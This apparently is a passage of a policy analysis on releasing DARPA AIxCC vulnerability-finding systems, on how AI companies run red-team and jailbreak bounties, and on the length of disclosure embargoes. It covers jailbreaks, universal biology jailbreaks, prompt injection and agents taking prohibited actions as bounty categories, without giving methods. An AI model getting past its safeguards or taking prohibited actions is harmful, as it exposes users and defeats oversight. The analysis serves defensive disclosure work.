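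*Hack to the Future*, by Helen Woeste, is OSTIF's own account. Ada Logics reproduced every issue before anyone contacted a maintainer, because maintainers already receive many worthless reports. Several reports came with a patch that one of the systems had written. Kudu Dynamics coordinated the work under DARPA's oversight.

Published counts of real vulnerabilities differ. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, and Woeste writes that Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues. Not all 27 were security problems. The Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of error when the library processes a file, so an input that only causes an error does not count as a vulnerability in POI. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the 27. Woeste gives no final number of security vulnerabilities.

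Some projects had fixed their bugs before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was probably because contest teams had already sent those projects their harnesses, which exposed the same bugs when run. Rediscovery, where a second party independently finds a weakness still under embargo, was harmless here because the second party was the maintainer. But releasing a testing tool can reveal a vulnerability even if nobody describes it.

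### The order of release

Carney's slides set out the schedule for the systems and the contest data.

| Artefact | Planned release |
|---|---|
| Systems by Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and Shellphish; SHERPA, a tool that writes harnesses | 8 August 2025, with the results |
| System by All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 10 August 2025 |
| Systems by 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse | 24 August 2025 |
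| Contest infrastructure, challenge code, results data and logs | October 2025, once maintainers had received the reports |

DARPA later confirmed that all seven systems had been released. The data took longer, and in February 2026 Zhang and colleagues still described the challenge code and the results database as awaiting public release. DARPA's *Open Source Archive* has since listed the challenges, the infrastructure and the scoring software, but it doesn't give publication dates, so readers cannot use it to determine how long maintainers had before publication.

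DARPA was right to hold the data back, because the data would have spared attackers the work of finding the vulnerabilities themselves. The early release of the tools is harder to defend. On 8 August, while the organisers were still reporting vulnerabilities to maintainers, Trail of Bits released a version of the second-placed system that runs on a typical laptop (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025). Anyone could have run it on the contest's target projects and perhaps found the same vulnerabilities. If the rules had given teams 90 days to publish instead of two weeks, the organisers could have finished more of the reporting first.

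### What happened to the released systems

Most of the systems turned out to be hard to use. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined the code of all seven and found three obstacles. The systems depended on the contest's cloud environment, which had shut down. Each team had built its own version of the same supporting services. Nobody could combine one team's best component with another's without rewriting it. Atlantis, the winning system, needed more than 20 cloud machines.

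In March 2026 Chin and colleagues called all seven systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams. That was too strong, because their own comparison listed standalone versions of three systems and a guide to running a fourth locally. When they presented the work at a conference in August, they applied the description only to "the majority". Maintenance has also been a problem. OpenSSF's slide deck *OSS-CRS* (2026) marks two of the seven systems as archived, three as inactive and two as active.

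Their remedy, also called OSS-CRS, is a shared framework that lets such systems run on one machine and exchange results. They moved three bug-finding parts of Atlantis into it, and each part took between one and just over four working days to move. They then ran Atlantis on eight projects for up to 24 hours each, using a 32-core computer and spending at most $50 per project on AI models.

The March version reports ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. That is at most $40 in AI fees per bug, excluding the cost of the computer. The August version reports seven bugs in six projects, one of high severity, and these lower figures are safer to cite. As of March, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs, and Chin and colleagues were withholding details until 30 days after each fix, the same interval Project Zero uses.

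DARPA paid the finalists to continue their work by examining important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The team behind FuzzingBrain reports 62 discoveries in 26 projects, and Woeste credits Team Atlanta with using OSS-CRS to find 25 in 16 projects. These totals may overlap. DARPA required the systems' publication so that ordinary maintainers would use them, but these discoveries were made by the people who built the systems and do not show that maintainers have adopted them.

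### Whether release favours defenders

Zhang and colleagues argue that publication is justified because the systems repair vulnerabilities as well as find them. If defenders can find and patch weaknesses before attackers exploit them, everyone is safer. The contest's design partly supports this argument, because patches earned three times as many points as proofs of vulnerability. The systems can also check a proposed change before it reaches users, when attackers cannot yet exploit it.

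The contest did not require working attacks, either. A crash shows that something is wrong, but an attacker usually has to do more to steal data or take control of a machine. In 2025, Brown, of Trail of Bits, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* that AI models were good at writing patches but much less skilled at writing exploits. Models have improved so much since then that this comment is weak support for releasing a similar tool today.

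The obvious objection is that attackers can use the same tool to find vulnerabilities and ignore the patching. Patching was also less reliable than finding vulnerabilities. From the contest's results, Zhang and colleagues report a patch accuracy of about 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits, but only 32% for Theori and 23% for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, whose invalid patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. They also tested two simpler AI agents on the same vulnerabilities and checked those agents' patches by hand. Many patches passed every automatic test but were wrong, some because they stopped the crash without removing its cause. In DARPA's first count of real vulnerabilities, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and none of the six vulnerabilities in C programs had a patch.

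Even a correct patch helps only after maintainers accept it and users install it. FuzzingBrain's own figures show that maintainers had confirmed 43 of its 62 reported vulnerabilities and patched 36. An attacker who found one of the 26 unpatched vulnerabilities with the same system could have used it immediately.

How much difference the release made depends on what attackers could already do. By April 2026, CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) was advising maintainers to try asking an AI agent to list the files most likely to contain vulnerabilities, and then to find one in each file. It credits this simple method to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. Attackers can use the same method without any contest system, which weakens the case against release. The case for release is also weaker, since maintainers have the same alternative.

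The difficulty of using these systems does not clearly protect anyone. Most volunteers cannot run a system that needs 20 cloud machines, but a well-funded criminal group or a government could rebuild the missing environment. OSS-CRS therefore probably helps volunteers more than it helps well-funded attackers, although it also helps attackers with less money. Companies that sell AI models can refuse service to customers they catch misusing these tools, but OSS-CRS also works with models that users run themselves.

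Counting publicly known discoveries is not enough to judge the release, because the finalists reported theirs to maintainers and published totals, while an attacker who found something with the same code would have every reason to keep quiet. There is good evidence that the systems help skilled defenders, but no comparable measure of how much they have helped attackers. On balance the release seems justified, mainly because simpler methods were soon available to both sides. A future organiser could lower the risk by running every finalist's system on the target projects and privately reporting all the vulnerabilities found before publishing any code.

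## Running a red-team bounty

A company that runs a red-team bounty pays outsiders who demonstrate weaknesses in its own AI system, and it usually asks them to keep their findings private until it agrees to publication. DARPA, by contrast, required its finalists to publish, and none of its own products was under attack.

Bounties and contests also produce different evidence. HackerOne, which hosts bounties for other companies, ran a ten-day contest with the training company Hack The Box. Bozdemir and Bertollo's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that 504 people registered and 217 took part, and that the share who solved each challenge fell from about 98% on the first to 34% on the last. A bounty normally stays open for months or years and pays for each accepted finding. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March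 2026, about 12 a month. That total doesn't show how often attempts succeed, because people report only the ones that worked.

Some programmes mix the two forms. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a new set of classifiers, AI systems that screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous content. Participants looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. The advertised prizes were $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a single "universal" jailbreak. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to four teams, including one whose jailbreak it called borderline-universal. An operator should expect such partial successes and say in advance what it will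 pay for them.

### Scope

The operator first decides which products and which kinds of failure the bounty covers. Jailbreaks are the hardest kind of failure to decide on. Anthropic runs a public bounty on HackerOne for its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 terms exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic also runs a separate programme, open only to accepted applicants, that pays for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information.

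OpenAI runs three programmes for different kinds of problems. Its security bounty covers ordinary vulnerabilities. In March 2026 it added a public safety bounty for problems that may not count as vulnerabilities, such as an AI agent taking prohibited actions on OpenAI's website at scale (OpenAI, 2026). The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private campaigns. Staff can move a report between the safety and security programmes, so a finder who picks the wrong one does not have to resubmit the report.

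*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025; later at USENIX Security 2026) provides the broadest evidence on scope. Piao, Li and Woods compiled a list of 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. For each company, they searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, a standard place for websites to post security contacts.

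Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying and 8% gave only a contact address. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 36%. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. The table shows how often those policies put some common problems in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
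| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions to the model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but vendors clearly prefer problems that resemble ordinary security failures. Their reasons for excluding others include a lack of demonstrable impact, behaviour they consider normal for a language model, and results that nobody can reliably reproduce. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Anthropic and OpenAI have still paid for jailbreaks where the possible harm is grave enough, as with biological weapons.

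Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into 46 that clarify how to report AI problems, 115 whose policies don't mention them, and 103 that either reject such reports or have no reporting channel. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI problems may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no mention of AI vulnerabilities in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study covers policies up to August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty opened, and the researchers could not examine private programmes.

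### Who may take part

An open bounty attracts more finders, but someone has to read all their reports. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted by TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The pause does not affect reports on the software supply chain or those already submitted, and Google has promised an update in early 2027. The curl project had ended its bounty in January. Intel has also suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000, but has not confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

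Limiting a bounty to invited participants keeps the number of submissions down. Anthropic (2025) made a later classifier bounty invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. An invitation-only bounty also lets the operator share material that it would not give to the public. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to a model with the same safeguards as the company's latest one, along with the harmful biology questions they must get it to answer.

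The drawback is that the operator may turn away capable people who have no record to show. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing confidential. Reviewing their work would take the operator some time, but far less than opening the whole programme would.

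### Safe harbour

Testing a system without permission can break the law or the company's terms of use. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't.

A finder's protection depends on how the policy is worded. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research done in good faith under its policy, but it decides in its "sole determination" who qualifies. The clause does not mention account suspension, which is a more likely penalty than legal action for someone who sends a chatbot hundreds of suspicious prompts. An operator can register test accounts and promise not to ban them for permitted tests. Anthropic already makes finders register with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic, so it could probably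 tell most finders from attackers.

A safe harbour can also cover work that earns no reward. In a 2024 version of its security bounty page, OpenAI directs reports about model behaviour elsewhere and offers no money for them, but it protects researchers who follow the policy. The company gives up little by doing this, and researchers do not have to guess correctly whether a problem is in scope before testing it.

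A company that runs a bounty can't waive other companies' rights. AI agents often use tools run by third parties, and OpenAI's safety bounty requires finders to follow those parties' terms when testing an agent's connections to them. An operator that wants its agents tested against outside services should therefore get permission from those services or build copies of them.

### What counts as a valid finding

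Most bounties require that the operator can reproduce a finding. Anthropic's public programme asks for a working demonstration and may reject theoretical reports written by AI. Attacks on language models vary in how reliably they can be reproduced, as the reruns in Gray Swan's contest showed.

OpenAI's safety bounty requires that an attack on a user's agent work at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that an attack can do serious damage even if it works only once. This objection is strong where attackers can keep trying, because an attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). The paper also quotes programme terms that accept less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the finder can show that the result was not a fluke, so the 50% rule may be less strict than the announcement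 suggests.

If an operator requires a minimum success rate, it should also set the number of attempts. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of reaching a 50% minimum in ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance in 100. A finder who may choose when to stop counting can improve those odds. A fair rule might require 50 fresh attempts, run by the operator, and allow a lower success rate for attacks that would cause serious harm.

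### Severity and price

Operators usually set the reward for a finding by its likely harm and the importance of the product. In October 2025 Google opened a bounty for its AI products that offered up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for the same attack in a standard one, SecurityWeek reported. Multipliers could raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

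OpenAI's security bounty has paid up to $100,000 since March 2025, up from $20,000. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and made that bounty permanent (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that had public information about their rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same price list for AI and ordinary vulnerabilities. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most ordinary ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than for the most severe ordinary vulnerability.

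Companies have no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, with levels from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

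This makes sense for measuring present danger but would work badly for setting rewards, because a finder who kept quiet would earn less than one whose technique had leaked. Anthropic does not say it will set rewards this way. An operator who wants to should score each finding as if it were public.

A bounty also needs a rule for products still in testing. Anthropic's public bounty treats a research preview or beta product as "non-core" for its first month, which presumably lowers the reward. This gives the company time to fix obvious problems, but it also gives finders a reason to delay reports until the month ends, which leaves early users exposed. A finder's only incentive to report sooner is the risk that someone else will report the same problem first.

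### Duplicates and the temptation to publish

That risk has grown. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, a 2026 announcement about its main bounty, says the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The average report is also three times as long, because people use AI agents to find vulnerabilities and write the reports.

Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can fully reproduce, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A finder may also go unpaid if Anthropic is already working on a fix. Anthropic discloses one such fix in its terms, so finders can spend their time elsewhere. It is redesigning how its coding tool, Claude Code, asks permission to run commands, and will probably close as duplicates any reports of problems the redesign would fix.

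If a programme receives V different vulnerabilities and D duplicate reports, and pays R only for the first report of each vulnerability, the average reward per report is R × V / (V + D). Suppose R is $10,000 and a programme received 1,000 different vulnerabilities and 200 duplicates in 2023. A report then had an 83% chance of being first and earned $8,333 on average. If duplicates rise 15-fold to 3,000 and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 25% and the average to $2,500.

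Google has not said how many duplicates it received in 2023 or how the number of different vulnerabilities has changed. The average depends heavily on the number of different vulnerabilities, and would be $6,250 if that number had also grown, to 5,000.

Now suppose that publishing at once would be worth $3,000 to the finder in reputation and new clients, but would forfeit the reward. In 2023 reporting was clearly the better choice. At an average of $2,500 it no longer is, for someone who thinks only about money. The operator could respond in several ways:

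- Raise the reward above $12,000, which makes a 25% chance worth more than $3,000. For 1,000 vulnerabilities this costs at least another $2 million.
- Pay $500 for each valid duplicate. This costs $1.5 million and raises the value of reporting to only $2,875, which is still too low. It also encourages people to have friends submit the same finding.
- Let every reporter, including those who came second, publish after the fix. If a later article is worth $1,000 to the finder, reporting is worth $3,500, and the operator pays nothing extra.

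Finders are most tempted to publish early after the operator has closed their report as a duplicate, since they no longer have a reward to lose. Their remaining reasons to wait are a sense of responsibility, the safe harbour and their standing on the bounty platform. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosing a vulnerability without the company's confirmation and make no exception for duplicates, so finders may have to stay silent even if they weren't paid. An operator should tell finders of duplicates when the earlier report arrived and when they will be able to publish.

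Paying only the first reporter encourages fast reporting, because a finder who waits may lose the bounty. But it also rewards hasty reports over careful ones. Anthropic limits this by requiring the first report to be fully reproducible, so a vague early submission does not win.

### When participants may publish

The programmes differ widely on publication.

| Programme | When a participant may publish |
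|---|---|
| Anthropic, public security bounty, May 2026 | After written confirmation from the company |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty, March 2026 | Only with express consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, security bounty, 2023 terms | After the company authorises it, with a target of 90 days from the report |
| OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications |
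| Google, main bounty | After reasonable advance notice to the company; Google itself publishes some reports from December 2026 |

In its public terms, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the terms set no deadline for its confirmation, so a finder who follows the rules may wait indefinitely. OpenAI's 2023 terms, as SiliconANGLE (2023) described them, did give a target. Neither company's terms are as firm as a disclosure deadline like Project Zero's.

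The two jailbreak programmes are stricter about disclosure. Anthropic's participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not the test questions, the design of the safeguards, which models they tested or who else took part. OpenAI's permanent biology bounty, which replaced the GPT-5.5 round, also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

### Google's automatic publication rule

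Google has moved in the other direction. Its Chrome browser bounty already publishes every reported security vulnerability after a delay. From 1 December 2026 the company is extending automatic publication to its main programme, the Google & Alphabet Vulnerability Reward Program. Google will publish a report on its bug-hunting site if it meets all of these conditions:

- The finder submitted it on or after 1 December 2026.
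- The programme rewarded it with $10,000 or more.
- At least 30 days have passed since the fix.
- At least seven days have passed since Google issued the reward and notified the finder.
- It did not come from a special event or grant that may involve unreleased products or features.

Suppose a finder submits a report on 5 January 2027, and Google fixes the vulnerability on 1 March and pays $12,000 on 20 March. The earliest publication date is 31 March, 30 days after the fix. If Google paid on 28 March instead, the earliest date would be 4 April, seven days after payment.

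Finders can remain anonymous and propose edits, for example to remove login cookies or other sensitive details. Google also makes its own privacy edits. The announcement does not include a way for finders to refuse publication. The first reports should appear in early 2027. Google hopes other companies will adopt a similar policy for all rewarded reports.

The rule removes a decision that a company might keep postponing, and it gives finders examples of what Google considers worth a large reward. Publishing 30 days after a fix is reasonably safe for a service that Google runs, because there is almost no patch gap, but it is riskier for software that users must update.

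The rule has some large gaps. The 30 days start only when Google fixes the vulnerability, so the rule does not pressure the company to fix anything, and a vulnerability that Google never fixes will never qualify. The rule also excludes rejected reports and those that earned less than $10,000, so outsiders cannot check whether Google rejects or underpays valid findings. The announcement does not mention the separate AI bounty, so the rule may not apply to most attacks on Google's AI products.

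### Do confidentiality terms buy silence?

The argument for confidentiality is strongest for biology jailbreaks. Like the attacks in Gray Swan's contest, a universal jailbreak may work on other companies' models and on later versions, which is a reason to restrict the details even after the company has fixed it. The test questions also need to stay secret so that the company can reuse them to compare its safeguards from year to year. Confidentiality also lets the company tell participants how its defences work, so they can test more thoroughly.

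Critics have complained about such terms since OpenAI opened its first bounty. In 2023 TechTarget wrote that non-disclosure agreements had long frustrated security researchers because they deprive finders of credit and let vendors fix vulnerabilities without telling anyone. Anthropic's jailbreak programme gives the company an indefinite right to publish whatever participants submit, but participants need its consent to publish their own work or to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's public security bounty, by contrast, explicitly lets finders report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

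Secrecy also hides how a company treats the people who submit reports. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. It suggests the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be rejecting reports to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects.

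The terms bar anyone who wants $35,000 or $50,000 for a jailbreak from publishing it, although someone who finds one without joining a programme can publish it. This secrecy is defensible for the attack itself, but much harder to defend for the number of reports received, the number accepted, the amounts paid and the time each repair took, none of which would help an attacker much. An operator could publish those figures every quarter and let finders say that they found a jailbreak, in which model and when the company fixed it. The agreement could expire after a year for everything except the attack text and the test questions.

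## Choosing the length of an embargo

Several of the bounties described above let a company keep a finding private for as long as it likes. A disclosure deadline, the date on which the finder will publish even if no fix exists, prevents this, but someone has to choose the number of days. A longer embargo allows more time for rediscovery and for attacks on users who have had no warning, while a shorter one leaves more users without a fix when the details come out.

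For years the usual embargo was 90 days. In the second half of 2026, Project Zero, Anthropic and GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, all announced a move towards 30 days, largely because of AI. Whether a shorter embargo makes sense depends on how often other people rediscover a flaw and how fast vendors fix it, both of which can be roughly estimated.

### The chance that someone else finds it

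Suppose other people find a particular weakness at a constant average rate of r per day. The chance that nobody finds it in T days is exp(−rT), so the chance of at least one rediscovery is 1 − exp(−rT).

Most published estimates are yearly and need converting to a daily rate, r. If others find 5.7% of weaknesses within a year, exp(−365r) is 0.943, so r is −ln(0.943)/365, or about 0.00016. For a 90-day embargo (T = 90), rT is 0.0145, which gives a 1.4% chance of rediscovery. A yearly chance of 20% gives an r of about 0.00061 and a 90-day chance of 5.4%. If rediscovery happens once a month on average, r is 1/30, rT is 3 and the 90-day chance is 95%.

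| Assumed rate | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 15 times the 20% rate | 24% | 42% | 56% |
| Once a month on average | 63% | 86% | 95% |

The first two rates come from research published in 2017. The third is a crude update, based on the 15-fold rise in duplicate reports at Google's main bounty. It is probably too high, because duplicates also increase when people report more vulnerabilities overall. The last is a guess at the worst case for weaknesses that AI models find easily.

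At the older rates, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk of rediscovery by less than four percentage points. At one rediscovery a month, the same cut lowers the risk much more, but rediscovery is still more likely than not within the 30 days. A seven-day embargo would be needed to lower the risk to about 21%.

The evidence for very high rediscovery rates is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a bug that let anyone complete purchases from an online store without paying. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Ten rediscoveries in 42 days is about one every four days, and at that rate even a seven-day embargo would fail about 81% of the time. But Anand picked the case because it was striking, and many people look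 for ways to get free goods, so we can infer little from it about how quickly others would find an obscure error in an image library.

### What the 2017 studies measured

The 5.7% figure comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits from a private group's collection, covering 2002 to 2016. All of them used vulnerabilities for which no public fix had existed. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stock. In the median 90-day period they found 0.87%, less than the 1.4% the formula gives. This is at least partly because outsiders found nothing in many short periods, which lowers the median. For 30-day periods, the median was zero.

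The same data supports a higher figure. Ablon and Bogart fitted a constant-rate model and estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its vulnerability becomes public. That rate implies a 13.5% chance of discovery within a year, or 3.5% within 90 days, which is more than double the usual figure. The 5.7% a year cited as the RAND result is therefore the lower of two estimates. They use different subsets of the exploits (192 for the yearly percentage, 127 for the lifetime), and the yearly percentages varied widely. Neither estimate counts attackers who found the same vulnerability and kept quiet.

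In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports in the records of four software projects. Of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, 12.7% had a second, independent reporter. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For the encryption library OpenSSL it was only two of 57, but its records of duplicates were poor.

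The 20% case is the top of the range in the study's first version, which *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* gives as 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers later lowered the estimate after finding that some Chrome duplicates came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice. Twenty per cent is still a reasonable figure for software like Android.

The constant rate also does not fit their data. For both Android and Chrome, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. In Android, 13.9% of vulnerabilities had a second reporter within a month and 21.9% within a year. A constant rate that produces 21.9% in a year would produce 2.0% in the first 30 days. In Chrome, 6.9% had a second reporter within the first month, while a constant rate would predict 0.9%.

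One likely reason is that some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, and somebody soon finds the easy ones again. Part of the pattern is an artefact of reporting, because people have little reason to report a weakness after its fix is public, so most late rediscoveries are missing from the records. Even allowing for that, applying the formula to a yearly percentage probably understates the risk in the first weeks. It also exaggerates what a shorter deadline can achieve, since much of the risk has already passed by day 30.

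A contest organiser can learn more from how many entrants found the same weakness than from any of these averages. If five of seven teams find it independently within a week, an outsider with similar tools probably will too, so the embargo should be short. The organiser can more safely set a longer embargo for a weakness that only one team found after a long search.

### The share still unfixed

The other half of the calculation is how many weaknesses remain unfixed at the deadline. Google Project Zero's public list gives the repair time for each report the team made in 2026. When the team last updated the list, on 3 November, 46 of those reports were at least 90 days old. Of these, 31 (67%) were still open after 30 days, 25 (54%) after 60 and nine (20%) after 90. Vendors can close a report either by fixing the weakness or by deciding not to fix it.

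Extending the deadline from 30 days to 90 lets vendors close 22 more reports before publication. It also gives other people 60 more days to find the 31 weaknesses still open at day 30. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, they would find an average of 0.3 weaknesses in that time, and at 20% a year about one. If each weakness were rediscovered once a month on average, they would find about 27. These are upper limits, because vendors fix some of the 31 during the extension.

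So at the older rates the longer deadline is clearly better. At one rediscovery a month, it looks worse only if everyone who rediscovers a weakness is an attacker. If one in ten is an attacker, attackers find each weakness about once in 300 days, and the extension lets them find at most six of the 31. The 22 additional repairs may well justify six secret discoveries by attackers.

If an attacker's secret discovery of a weakness does as much harm as publishing it unfixed, the longer and shorter deadlines are equally harmful when attackers find each weakness about once every seven weeks. Bilge and Dumitraş observed a large rise in attacks after disclosure, so publication is probably more harmful than secret discovery, which favours the longer deadline.

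The main assumption favoring the longer embargo is that vendors would work no faster under a 30-day deadline. If the shorter deadline led them to finish half of those 22 repairs by day 30, the extension would gain only 11 repairs, and it would break even if attackers made about one discovery every 11 weeks. The comparison also assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that a fix protects all users as soon as it is released, neither of which is true.

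### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

Project Zero has the longest public record on this question. From 13 February 2015 to 29 July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 issues (84.5%) within 90 days, according to the team's regularly updated policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019). They fixed another 238 during a 14-day grace period, which brings the total to 96.9%. The team published the other 60 before users had a patch.

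For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Under Project Zero's deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster across seven years of reports on the same product, and another released security updates twice as often.

This shows that large vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. It is weaker evidence that the deadline caused the improvement, because there is no comparison group and the team picked the two unnamed vendors itself. Security practice may have improved over those years anyway.

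Vendors closed only six of the 46 reports on the 2026 list between days 31 and 60, then 16 between days 61 and 90. This increase shortly before the deadline suggests that vendors plan around it. If they do, many could probably finish sooner. However, release schedules explain some of the increase. Samsung closed five reports of different ages on the same day, 6 October.

Vendors were also slower in 2026 than the long-run record suggests. They closed 80% of the 46 reports within 90 days, and three more within the grace period. Six were still open past their deadline on 3 November. Five of these concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones, and three of the five dated from March.

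A deadline helps a small project much less. GNOME (2026) had used 90 days for years, and the person who tracks its security reports noticed that maintainers almost always either fixed a problem within one to three weeks or never fixed it. After publication, contributors who did not normally maintain the program would sometimes try to repair it, so a long embargo delayed help from the only people likely to provide it. GNOME therefore expected 30 days to suit it better even without the increase in AI-generated reports.

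### The current rules

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced its "Full X" policy, which replaces the "90+30" rule it had used since 2021. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* explains that X is the number of days between the report and publication, whatever the vendor does.

| Policy | Deadline if there is no fix | Details if a fix comes first |
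|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, "Full X" | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | On the same date as without a fix |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | Full details 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | Full details 30 days after the patch |
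| GNOME, reports from 1 August 2026 | 30 days | As soon as the fix is out |
| OpenAI, policy of June 2025 | None by default | No set interval |

All of these except GNOME's cover weaknesses that an organisation finds in other people's software. Outsiders' reports about Anthropic's or OpenAI's own products fall under the bounty terms described earlier instead. Project Zero and Anthropic normally allow only seven days when attackers are already using the weakness.

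OpenAI read the same trend in nearly the opposite way. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly. OpenAI therefore left the timing of disclosure open, but kept the right to publish if, for example, the public interest required it. This is considerate to maintainers, but it brings back the arrangement that Project Zero's researchers had abandoned because fixes took too long.

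The table shows the effect of Full X for a few repair dates. Its first column gives the day a vendor releases its fix, and the others give the day Project Zero publishes the details. The 47- and 83-day cases and their dates under the old rule come from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| Fix released | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
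| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, 17 days before the fix |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, 23 days before the fix | Day 30, 53 days before the fix |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

Full 90 gives a vendor that fixes weaknesses quickly a longer period of secrecy than it had before. If the vendor fixes a weakness on day 10, its users have 80 days instead of 30 to install the update before publication, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. The policy becomes much stricter only when X falls.

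### Whether severity should set the date

Project Zero gives every weakness the same deadline. It argues, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that severity changes the impact on users but not the likelihood that attackers will find the weakness. The team also says it reports only serious problems and now finds too many to negotiate over each one. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* instead allows 15 more days for less severe weaknesses.

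Severity alone is no reason to change the publication date, so Project Zero's argument is not incomplete just because it considers the likelihood of a discovery and not the harm. Let A(T) be the expected harm from attackers who find a weakness during an embargo of T days, and B(T) the expected harm from publishing it unfixed on day T. If a weakness is s times as severe, both harms grow by the same factor and the total becomes s × (A(T) + B(T)). The same T minimizes this total for any s.

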